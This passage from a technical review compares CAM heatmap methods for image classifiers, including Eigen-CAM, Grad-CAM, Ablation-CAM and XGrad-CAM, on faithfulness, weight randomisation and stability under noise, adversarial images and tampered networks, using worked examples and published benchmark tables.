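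Individual heatmaps varied widely around these averages, though. In the photographs, Eigen-CAM's best heatmaps were about as concentrated on the target as Grad-CAM's, but its worst were far less so. In the best quarter of the photographs, at least 85.6% of Eigen-CAM's heat lay inside the target, against 85.2% for Grad-CAM. In the worst quarter, the share was at most 13.4% for Eigen-CAM and 48.2% for Grad-CAM. In at least a quarter of the scans, Eigen-CAM put almost no heat on the tumour.

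This pattern could arise because the strongest activation sometimes comes from the background, as in the earlier texture example, or because the software returned the first component with the wrong sign for some images. The study did not correct the sign, which is risky with EfficientNet's activation function, Swish, and riskier here because the researchers took the feature maps before that function, where the values can be more negative.

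A wrong sign can make a heatmap much worse, as the same study's test with singular vectors of the gradients showed. Repeating the Eigen-CAM tests with the sign corrected would show how much of its poor result comes from the method itself. Until that is done, the figures are good evidence against using uncorrected Eigen-CAM on such a layer, but weaker evidence about networks with ReLUs.

In the standard EfficientNet design, a normalisation step after the last convolution rescales each channel separately. If the researchers took the output of the convolution itself, Eigen-CAM could also give a large weight to a channel whose values are small by the time they reach the head, because the method depends on the size of the activations at the chosen layer.

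The comparison also leaves out some images on which Eigen-CAM might have an advantage. The researchers discarded photographs in which the predicted class had no labelled box, and the classifier clearly got these wrong.

### Small tumours

The size of the target affects all these methods, as the results for individual tumour types show. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, less than one cell of the 8 by 8 grid. Eigen-CAM's median lift for them was 0.25 and Grad-CAM's was 0.84, so both did worse than an even heatmap. Eigen-CAM's hottest point fell inside the tumour in 6.0% of these scans, compared with 1.3% for Grad-CAM. Pituitary tumours were the only type on which Eigen-CAM did better by that measure.

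Both methods did better on meningiomas, which usually have sharp edges. Grad-CAM reached a lift of 3.01 and Eigen-CAM only 1.03. Gliomas covered a similar number of cells, but Grad-CAM's lift fell to 1.30 and Eigen-CAM's to 0.69. *SVD-Fusion CAM* suggests that the classifier may use swelling and displaced tissue around a glioma, outside the outline that the doctors drew. A faithful heatmap would then have lower lift because it highlighted that tissue. Low lift on gliomas is therefore ambiguous, but there is no reason here to think that Eigen-CAM highlighted the surrounding tissue.

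### XGrad-CAM and the missing Ablation-CAM

XGrad-CAM also performed poorly in this study. On the photographs it scored 0.5507 on deletion and 0.6744 on insertion, close to Eigen-CAM, although on VGG-16 it had been about as faithful as Ablation-CAM. The results differ because the activation function and layer in this study allow negative values, which make XGrad-CAM's weights unstable and can even reverse the sign of the sum it divides by.

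Suppose a map has two cells, with values of 2 and −3 and gradients of 1 and 0. The first cell raises the class score by 2, and small changes in the second have no effect. XGrad-CAM's weight is 2 / (2 − 3) = −2, so the heatmap has −4 in the first cell and 6 in the second. After the final ReLU, only the second cell is highlighted, even though small changes in it don't affect the score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* acknowledges this problem and doesn't treat the result as evidence about XGrad-CAM on the networks Fu and colleagues designed it for.

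The study compares only methods that need a similar amount of computation, so it leaves out Ablation-CAM. XGrad-CAM's result can't be used in its place, because the published version of Ablation-CAM doesn't divide by the sum of a map's cells. In the earlier direct comparison on a partly blocked VGG-16, Eigen-CAM misplaced far more heat than Ablation-CAM. VGG-16 uses ReLUs, so Swish cannot explain that result.

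### Randomising the classifier's weights

Weight randomisation tests whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The researcher makes a heatmap of an image, replaces some of the trained weights with random numbers and makes a second heatmap of the same image. If the method explains the network, the two heatmaps should usually differ, because the altered network no longer decides in the same way.

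*SVD-Fusion CAM* did this on 60 brain scans, with five sets of random weights. It randomized the classifier head first, then added earlier layers in stages. The table shows the absolute rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomization. A value of 1 means the cells kept exactly the same order or exactly reversed it.

| Method | Head only | Back to a middle block | Back to an early block |
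|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

Eigen-CAM's first value follows from its definition. The heatmap depends only on the target layer's activations, which the network computes before the head. Changing the head's weights therefore doesn't change the heatmap, and the correlation is 1 for every image and every set of random weights. The experiment confirms only that the code implements the formula correctly.

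In the texture example from the Eigen-CAM section, one channel responds to a background texture in the first two locations, and another responds to an object in the third. Two classifiers could share these feature maps, with the first basing its class score only on the object and the second only on the texture.

| Method | Classifier that uses the object | Classifier that uses the texture |
|---|---|---|
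| Grad-CAM | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

Eigen-CAM produces the same heatmap for both classifiers, although their decisions depend on different parts of the image, so it can be right for only one of them, in this case the second. The same problem arises within a single network when two classes depend on different features. For the brain-scan classifier, one Eigen-CAM heatmap would have to explain both "glioma" and "no tumour".

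Eigen-CAM does better at the later stages in the table. When the researchers also randomised layers before the target layer, its correlation fell to 0.539 and then to 0.387, so its heatmap does depend on the trained feature extractor. *SVD-Fusion CAM* compares Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM to edge detectors, but a real edge detector would give the same output at every stage. The middle-stage values are imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.217 across the random draws for Eigen-CAM.

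Because the measure ignores the sign, even unrelated heatmaps have an average above zero. This average would be about 0.1 for 64 independent cells, and it is higher for heatmaps because their neighbouring cells tend to be similar. Grad-CAM's 0.330 therefore doesn't mean that a third of its heatmap was preserved. A low value is only a minimum requirement, since a method that returned random heatmaps would also pass this test.

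### When Eigen-CAM matches Grad-CAM

Eigen-CAM did much better on ResNets in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny pictures, and ResNet-50 on 50 ImageNet classes for which object outlines were available. They took both heatmaps from the last convolutional block and measured faithfulness with pixel flipping, a form of deletion in which lower scores are better.

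Arrighi and colleagues also compared three ways of training. The standard method, cross-entropy, trains the network and its class outputs together. The other two train the network to produce similar internal representations for pictures of the same class, and the researchers added a linear classifier afterwards.

| Training | CIFAR-10, Eigen-CAM | CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | ImageNet classes, Eigen-CAM | ImageNet classes, Grad-CAM |
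|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Triplet | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM score almost the same with standard training. On the ImageNet classes, Grad-CAM is slightly ahead in all three rows. With standard training, its hottest point fell on the object in 84% of those pictures, compared with 83% for Eigen-CAM.

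The settings may explain why this result is very different from the one on PASCAL VOC. The last block of a ResNet ends in a ReLU, so it has no negative activations. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures usually show one main object, while VOC photographs often contain objects from several classes. If the only prominent object is the one the network predicts, the strongest activations and the evidence for that class will mostly be in the same place.

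A tie on pixel flipping therefore means that Eigen-CAM found the pixels the classifier needed in these pictures, but not that its heatmap would follow the decision if the classifier relied on something less prominent. In a test of that kind, Arrighi and colleagues compared the heatmaps for the predicted class and another class chosen at random. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical heatmaps. With standard training, Grad-CAM scored 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on the ImageNet classes. They left Eigen-CAM's entries blank because it cannot make different heatmaps for different classes, but reusing its one heatmap for both would give a score of 1.

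### The use of a class-blind heatmap

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin see it as a strength that Eigen-CAM does not use the class, because the feature extractor can work properly even when the classification head makes a mistake. One of their two misclassified examples is the collie that VGG-16 labelled "dogsled". In the other, the network's top predictions were "stole" at 15%, "kimono" at 6% and "Windsor tie" at 5.5%, and Eigen-CAM highlighted the area of the tie.

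The examples show that Eigen-CAM can find a relevant object when the top guess is wrong, but the calculation doesn't connect the highlighted region with the class "Windsor tie". A person makes that connection after looking at the picture, and two selected images don't show how often this would be possible.

Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any class, including the correct one when the network predicts another. Selvaraju used a sharper version of Grad-CAM to examine VGG-16's mistakes, making one heatmap for the predicted class and one for the correct class. Some predictions that looked unreasonable had understandable causes. Comparing the two heatmaps can show what evidence the network used for the wrong answer and whether it also detected evidence for the right one. Eigen-CAM doesn't allow this comparison because it produces the same heatmap for both classes.

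A heatmap for a wrong answer isn't necessarily distorted, although the argument for Eigen-CAM assumes it is. Mopuri and colleagues found that some ImageNet pictures that VGG-16 had supposedly misclassified contained both the predicted object and the labelled one. Their heatmaps for the predicted classes highlighted objects that the labels had left out, such as a loafer or a macaque. In these cases the labels were at fault, and only a heatmap for the predicted class could reveal it.

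Eigen-CAM has a clearer advantage when there is no class to explain. The networks that Arrighi and colleagues trained on similarities produce a list of numbers describing each picture, with no class scores. Grad-CAM needed the extra linear classifier to calculate a gradient, whereas Eigen-CAM could use the feature maps directly. Eigen-CAM also suits generic object proposal, the task of drawing boxes that should contain an object of any class. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report an improvement of at least 15% on this task in the abstract of their 2021 paper.

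The distinction affects what a doctor can conclude from a heatmap. *Detection of Interpretable and Fine-Grained Brain Tumor Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a study of tumour classification, correctly describes Eigen-CAM's heatmaps as class-independent. If such a heatmap highlights a tumour, the network's features respond strongly to that area, but the classifier may have based its diagnosis on something else, such as the edge of the skull.

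If the heatmap misses the tumour, the features may still contain information about it. Eigen-CAM keeps only the strongest pattern in the features, and the tumour may appear in a weaker one that the head uses. A better way to test whether a mistake comes from the head is to freeze the feature extractor and train a new linear classifier on its output, as Arrighi and colleagues did for a different purpose. If the new classifier correctly classifies similar held-out images, the features contained the necessary information and the original head failed to use it.

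## Which heatmaps stay stable under noise and attack?

In a benchmark on ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM's heatmaps changed more under image noise than those of Grad-CAM or Eigen-CAM, even though Ablation-CAM avoids the sudden jumps that gradients can make. However, those jumps occur only in some networks, and researchers also use "robustness" to mean things other than stability under noise.

### Three meanings of robustness

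In the simplest sense, a heatmap is stable if it stays the same when a small change to the picture barely affects the classifier's output. If a photograph of a collie becomes slightly grainier and the network still gives "collie" a probability of 90%, it has probably used the same evidence, so the heatmap shouldn't change. Explanations often change anyway. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) added noise to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, at levels too low to change the network's output much. The similarity between the explanations before and after the noise fell faster than the network's accuracy. Those explanations gave every pixel its own value, though, so the result may not apply to CAMs, which are much coarser.

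An adversarial change looks tiny to a person, but an attacker has chosen it to make the network give a different answer. When the answer changes, a faithful heatmap for it should usually change too. *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (2022) found that the regions Grad-CAM highlights shift as the attack gets stronger, in VGG-16, two ResNets and Inception-v3. This shift is not in itself a fault, because a heatmap that stayed the same when the answer changed from "collie" to "teapot" would not help explain the mistake.

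Stability can also refer to how heatmaps respond to changes in the network. An attacker can train a classifier further so that it predicts as well as before but produces misleading heatmaps. Resistance to this tampering is useful, but an unchanged heatmap is correct only if the network still relies on the same evidence, which further training can also change. Stability is therefore clearly desirable only under noise that doesn't change the output.

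### Gradients can jump and score drops cannot

In a head built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the gradient that Grad-CAM uses stays constant as the activations change, until a ReLU switches on or off or a max-pooling unit selects a different input. The gradient can then jump. Ablation-CAM uses the drop in the class score when a feature map is removed. Class scores change continuously with the activations, so the difference between two of them does too.

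Suppose two feature maps are active in different places, with total activations s_1 and s_2, and the class score is

y = s_1 + 3 × ReLU(s_2 − 1)

With s_1 = 1, a small rise in s_2 has these effects:

| s_2 | Class score | Gradients | Drops | Grad-CAM heatmap | Ablation-CAM heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1.01 | 1.03 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 0.03 | 0.33, 1 | 1, 0.03 |

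Grad-CAM's hot spot moves from the first location to the second, although the second map contributes only 0.03 of the score. Ablation-CAM's heatmap hardly changes.

Continuity rules out jumps in the score drops, but the drops may still be sensitive to noise. If the class score never changes by more than L times the change in the activations, a drop never changes by more than 2L times that amount, because both scores in the subtraction can move. If L is large, a small change in the activations can still change a drop a lot. The gradient also usually jumps less in a real network than in this example. VGG-16's head has 8,192 ReLUs, and when a little noise switches a few of them, each accounts for only a small part of the gradient.

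The head of a GAP network has no ReLUs for noise to switch on or off, so Grad-CAM's weights for a class are the same for every image, and noise can affect the heatmap only through the feature maps. In the published version of Ablation-CAM, noise also affects the weights, because each map's weight depends on how active the map is. If noise makes one map 10% more active everywhere, the map's contribution to the heatmap rises by 10% in Grad-CAM and by 21% in Ablation-CAM, before rescaling and ignoring the division by y_c. We should therefore expect Ablation-CAM to be less stable than Grad-CAM on ResNets, which are GAP networks.

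Dividing by y_c also causes problems when the class score is close to zero. With drops of 1.5 and −0.75, a score of 0.02 gives weights of 75 and −37.5, and a score of 0.01 gives 150 and −75. Rescaling the heatmap hides this magnification. But if the score falls to −0.01, the weights become −150 and 75, and the heatmap shows the evidence against the class instead, because of the sign problem described earlier. The raw drop doesn't have this sudden jump, and neither does the slope version when the activations are non-negative. The slope version divides by the map's total activation, which can also be tiny, but then multiplies the result by the equally faint map.

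### Eigen-CAM and the gap between singular values

Eigen-CAM's stability depends on how far the strongest pattern in the target layer stands out from the next one. When the first singular value, σ_1, is well above the second, σ_2, a little noise barely changes the heatmap. When they are nearly equal, noise can make the second pattern the strongest, and the heatmap can then highlight a different part of the image.

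Wedin's theorem, a standard result in matrix theory, gives a bound. Suppose noise adds a table of changes, E, to the table of activations. Treat the old and new heatmaps as lists of numbers and let θ be the angle between them, ignoring their signs. Then

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σ_1 − σ_2)

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E.

For example, suppose a layer has two locations. Only channel 1 is active at the first, with a value of 4.1, and only channel 2 is active at the second, with a value of 4.0. The singular values are also 4.1 and 4.0, and the heatmap is (1, 0). If noise raises the 4.0 to 4.2, the heatmap becomes (0, 1). The theorem doesn't limit this change, because the right side of the bound is 2 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 4 and a sine is never above 1. If the second value had been 1.0, the same noise could have turned the heatmap by at most about 7 degrees, since 2 × 0.2 / 3.1 ≈ 0.13.

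If the class score were the sum of the two activations, the rise from 4.0 to 4.2 would change Grad-CAM's heatmap only from (1, 0.98) to (0.98, 1), and Ablation-CAM's from (1, 0.95) to (0.95, 1).

The heatmap switches this completely only when the patterns don't overlap. If each channel also has an activation of 0.5 at the other location, the singular values move apart to about 4.55 and 3.55, and the noise changes Eigen-CAM's heatmap from (1, 0.90) to (0.90, 1). After a ReLU, many channels in a real layer are active in the same places, which tends to strengthen the first pattern and widen the gap. Large switches are therefore less likely, but they remain a risk in a picture with two separate objects of similar strength. The full decomposition produces both singular values, so a user can check the gap for each picture.

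The bound also doesn't constrain the sign that the decomposition returns. On layers with negative activations, or in software that centres activations, a small change in the picture could flip that sign and invert the heatmap.

### How to score stability

The usual measure is maximum sensitivity. The researcher makes several noisy copies of a picture, produces a heatmap for each one and records the largest difference from the original heatmap. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an average instead. Their Explanation Reliability Index is

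ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ is the expected difference between the explanations before and after a small, non-adversarial change. A value of 1 means the explanation doesn't change.

The two measures can give different impressions of stability. If nine of ten noisy copies change the heatmap by 0.1 and the other changes it by 2, the maximum sensitivity is 2, but the average is 0.29, which gives an ERI of 0.78. The maximum is more useful for a heatmap that occasionally jumps from one object to another, while the average describes what a user will normally see.

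Sengupta and colleagues also apply the index to other changes, such as model updates that barely affect predictions. This is reasonable for a tiny change in the network's weights, but less so for two separately trained networks. Such networks can agree on nearly every picture while relying on different evidence, and faithful heatmaps would then differ.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) included useless constant heatmaps as controls in a test on 184 images. These controls had a maximum sensitivity of 0.00, compared with 0.91 to 1.09 for three gradient methods. Sengupta and colleagues present their index as a complement to faithfulness measures, not a replacement.

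Choosing a network by the stability of its heatmaps would be risky for a similar reason. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) tracked Grad-CAM's sensitivity to small input changes during training. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the heatmaps became clearly more sensitive as the networks became more accurate, so a half-trained network would have scored better on stability.

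### Measurements with noisy pictures

Several publications describe Ablation-CAM as stable without measuring its stability. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) credits it with "more stable and interpretable explanations". *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes its heatmaps as robust to gradient instability. This is necessarily true because the method uses no gradients, but the heatmaps can still be unstable for other reasons.

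Direct measurements are rare. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, provide one as part of a large benchmark of explanation methods. They measured maximum sensitivity to Gaussian noise, and they also asked people to compare heatmaps before and after a disturbance. For some pairs, a light disturbance had left the network's correct prediction unchanged. For others, a strong disturbance had changed the label. People rated how much the explanation had changed on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the results for ResNet-50:

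| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Rated change, same label | Rated change, new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 | 2.22 | 4.65 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.93 | 2.26 | 4.25 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1.44 | 3.07 | 4.17 |

A good heatmap should score low in the first two columns and high in the third. Grad-CAM is the best of the three methods in every column, and Ablation-CAM is the worst. The human ratings are useful support for the sensitivity scores because the two measures are only weakly correlated (about 0.1 across the whole benchmark).

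The third column needs care because the pictures with a new label were also disturbed more strongly. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class, yet people rated the change in its heatmaps at 4.25 on average. Much of the change in that column must therefore come from the disturbance rather than the new label.

The sensitivity scores are also uncertain. The standard deviations over five runs are 0.35 for Grad-CAM and 0.48 for Ablation-CAM. If these describe the spread between runs, the gap between the methods is about two standard errors. Kazmierczak and colleagues also did not normalise the measure, so a method can score worse just because its heatmaps have more heat overall.

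Still, double counting the activations would shift the result in this direction on a GAP network. The benchmark's scores for XGrad-CAM (0.88) and HiResCAM (0.91) support this explanation. Both are close to Grad-CAM's 0.92, and all three methods should produce the same heatmap when the target layer feeds GAP directly. If the benchmark used the published fraction, as pytorch-grad-cam does, the slope version of Ablation-CAM should have scored about 0.9 too. The extra instability would then come from the weight formula, not from removing feature maps.

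It didn't buy any extra faithfulness either. On a faithfulness test that used ROAD, Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM all scored 0.12 on this network.

Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that methods such as Eigen-CAM give more consistent explanations because they remove confusing components. In their figures, Eigen-CAM is more stable than Grad-CAM on two transformers but not on ResNet-50. The biomedical survey's statement that Eigen-CAM "suppresses noise" therefore doesn't mean that it is consistently more stable than Grad-CAM.

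This benchmark doesn't include a network with fully connected layers, where ablation ought to do best. In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) tested such a network, VGG-16, but did not include Ablation-CAM. Their figures for Score-CAM, which also gets its weights without gradients, give some idea of how much the jumps matter. They changed each value in the normalised picture by at most 0.02, ten times per picture, and measured maximum sensitivity with Captum, which divides the change in the heatmap by the size of the original heatmap.

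| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0625 | 0.0212 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0525 | 0.0199 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0466 | 0.0193 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3576 | 0.5299 |

Grad-CAM's heatmaps are about three times as sensitive on VGG-16 as on ResNet-50. Score-CAM's heatmaps, which don't depend on gradients, are also 2.4 times as sensitive on VGG-16, so most of the difference must come from the feature maps or the network as a whole, and gradients explain only a modest part. Grad-CAM is 34% more sensitive than Score-CAM on VGG-16 and 10% more sensitive on ResNet-50. This fits the idea that gradient weights jump only in VGG-16, which has ReLUs in its head.

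All these changes are small in absolute terms. Even on VGG-16, Grad-CAM's heatmap changed by at most about 6% of its size, while integrated gradients, which scores each pixel separately, changed by 36%. For ordinary camera noise, the choice of CAM weights probably matters less than choosing a CAM over a pixel-level method. The study of sensitivity during training found the same order of networks for Grad-CAM. VGG-16 was the most sensitive, followed by ResNet-50 and then a small ConvNeXt.

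*COSE* (2023) combines consistency and sensitivity in a single score, so a method can't do well just by never changing its heatmap. Grad-CAM had the best score in 65% of network-dataset combinations, followed by BlurIG, a pixel-level method, with 22.5%.

Grad-CAM can also become unstable when computed from the confidence instead of the class score. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found that heatmaps computed this way were almost completely dark when the network's output was close to 1, because of the saturation described earlier.

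### Noise added to the gradients

He, Pan and Yao (2025) found in *CF-CAM* that Grad-CAM was the least robust of four methods when they added noise to the gradients rather than to the image. They used a ResNet-50 that classified chest X-rays as normal or tuberculous. The other three methods were Grad-CAM++, a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM++, and their own CF-CAM, which groups similar channels and smooths the gradients within each group. They included Ablation-CAM in their faithfulness comparison but not in this test. Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM would both have scored perfectly in it because neither uses gradients.

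He et al. compared the heatmaps before and after adding noise, using a structural similarity score where 1 means identical. Grad-CAM scored about 0.2 at every noise level. Grad-CAM++ and its variant started near 0.8 and fell to about 0.65 as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 1 to 10. CF-CAM scored highest throughout.

Oddly, ten times as much noise made no difference to Grad-CAM, probably because even the lowest level swamped the gradients. In a GAP network with a linear weight of 0.05 and 49 cells, the gradient in each cell is only about 0.001. Unless He and colleagues scaled the noise to the gradients, noise with a standard deviation of 1 is a thousand times larger. Averaging over the cells reduces the noise only to about 0.14. Grad-CAM's weights are then almost entirely noise, and making that noise ten times larger has no effect on a rescaled heatmap.

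The other methods may do better because they depend less on the gradients. In Grad-CAM++, even random gradients give every feature map a positive weight. With 2,048 maps, the random differences between weights largely average out, so the heatmap resembles a plain sum of the maps. CF-CAM passes its weights through a softmax, which also makes them all positive and, when the gradients are near 0.001, nearly equal. A plain sum is hard to disturb, but it doesn't depend on the class being explained, so it gives the same heatmap for "normal" and "tuberculosis".

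So this experiment is weak evidence about noisy X-rays. Noise in an image reaches the gradients, as He and colleagues argue, but it can't change Grad-CAM's weights in a GAP network if the class is fixed and the target layer feeds the pooling.

*EigenGradCAM with AugSmooth* (2026) also adds noise inside the calculation. It reports that the main direction in Eigen-Grad-CAM remains somewhat unstable when the picture varies slightly, and tries to fix this by averaging over 50 noisy versions of Grad-CAM's weights. The evidence is a visual comparison on one brain scan. The scan itself never changes, so the comparison doesn't show how the heatmap would respond to a slightly different scan.

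### Adversarial pictures

The original papers on Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM both present their methods as robust to adversarial noise, but they support this with three pictures in total and no measured score.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin attacked VGG-16 with two ImageNet photographs altered by DeepFool, a method that searches for a very small change that makes a network choose another class. Eigen-CAM's heatmaps were "almost identical" before and after the attack, while those of Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations changed. They concluded that adversarial noise mainly affects the fully connected layers.

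If each Grad-CAM heatmap was made for the class the network predicted for that image, which is the usual default, both the image and the class being explained changed between the two heatmaps. Making both heatmaps for the original class would isolate the effect of changing the image.

An attack can reverse the decision by changing the feature maps and still leave the Eigen-CAM heatmap unchanged, so an unchanged heatmap does not show that the attack took effect in the head. Suppose a background texture has an activation of 10 in one place, and two weaker features have activations of 0.6 and 0.5 in other places. The head gives the texture no weight and chooses the class whose weak feature is stronger. An attack that swaps the values 0.6 and 0.5 reverses the decision, but Eigen-CAM's heatmap shows only the texture both times.

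Desai and Ramaswamy made the fairer comparison by using heatmaps for the same class before and after the attack. They altered a photograph of a boxer dog so that VGG-16's confidence in "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%. Ablation-CAM's heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which they regard as evidence of robustness.

The fall in confidence is misleading, though. It requires the "boxer" score to drop by about 8.2 relative to the combined weight of the other classes, which an attack can achieve just by raising another class's score. The evidence for "boxer" might then be unchanged, in which case a stable heatmap would be correct. Because the heatmap is rescaled, it would also look the same if the evidence had only become weaker.

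Desai and Ramaswamy didn't show Grad-CAM's heatmaps for this photograph, so we can't conclude from this example that ablation is more robust than gradients. A better test would apply the same attack to many pictures, make every heatmap for a fixed class, and record how much that class's score changed.

### Networks trained to mislead

A network's accuracy doesn't show whether someone has trained it to display misleading heatmaps. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compares networks that detect fake irises. Those trained to display misleading heatmaps were 97.7% accurate, and those trained with helpful human annotations were 97.2% accurate.

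They also altered four ImageNet networks and compared the heatmaps for 5,000 pictures before and after. The table gives the mean squared difference between the heatmaps, where 0 means no change. The comparison did not include Ablation-CAM.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.116 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
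| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean version | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

Eigen-CAM's heatmaps changed less than Grad-CAM's on three networks, but on ConvNeXt they changed more than those of any other method in the study. Piland and colleagues call the method inconsistent across architectures. Eigen-CAM's heatmaps don't depend on the head's weights, so the alteration must have changed the feature maps. ConvNeXt's activations can be negative, and an inverted sign in some of the heatmaps could explain part of the large change.

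Small differences in this table are not reliable. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should give the same heatmaps on ResNet and Inception if the target layer feeds GAP, but their results differ by 0.015 and 0.025. Eigen-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM on DenseNet is 0.03, hardly larger than those discrepancies. Its leads on ResNet and Inception are much too large for such discrepancies to explain.

DiffGradCAM takes the gradient of a difference between class scores, and the version in the table subtracts the average score of all the other classes. Its heatmaps are almost identical to Grad-CAM's on unaltered networks, but on the altered ResNet they changed only a quarter as much as Grad-CAM's. Training to mislead may have added the same term to every class score, as in the tampered network described earlier, and the subtraction cancels such a term. Ablation-CAM would also be vulnerable to a shared term. But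 the subtraction didn't help on ConvNeXt, so a shared term can't be the whole explanation.

A heatmap that changes greatly in this table may still be accurate, because the altered network may have started to use other parts of the picture. In that case, an unchanged heatmap would be misleading. Piland and colleagues rejected deletion and insertion tests as unsuitable for altered networks, but masking the newly highlighted regions would help determine whether the network uses them. If its confidence fell sharply, the network would have come to depend on those regions, and if its confidence hardly fell, the new heatmap would be misleading.
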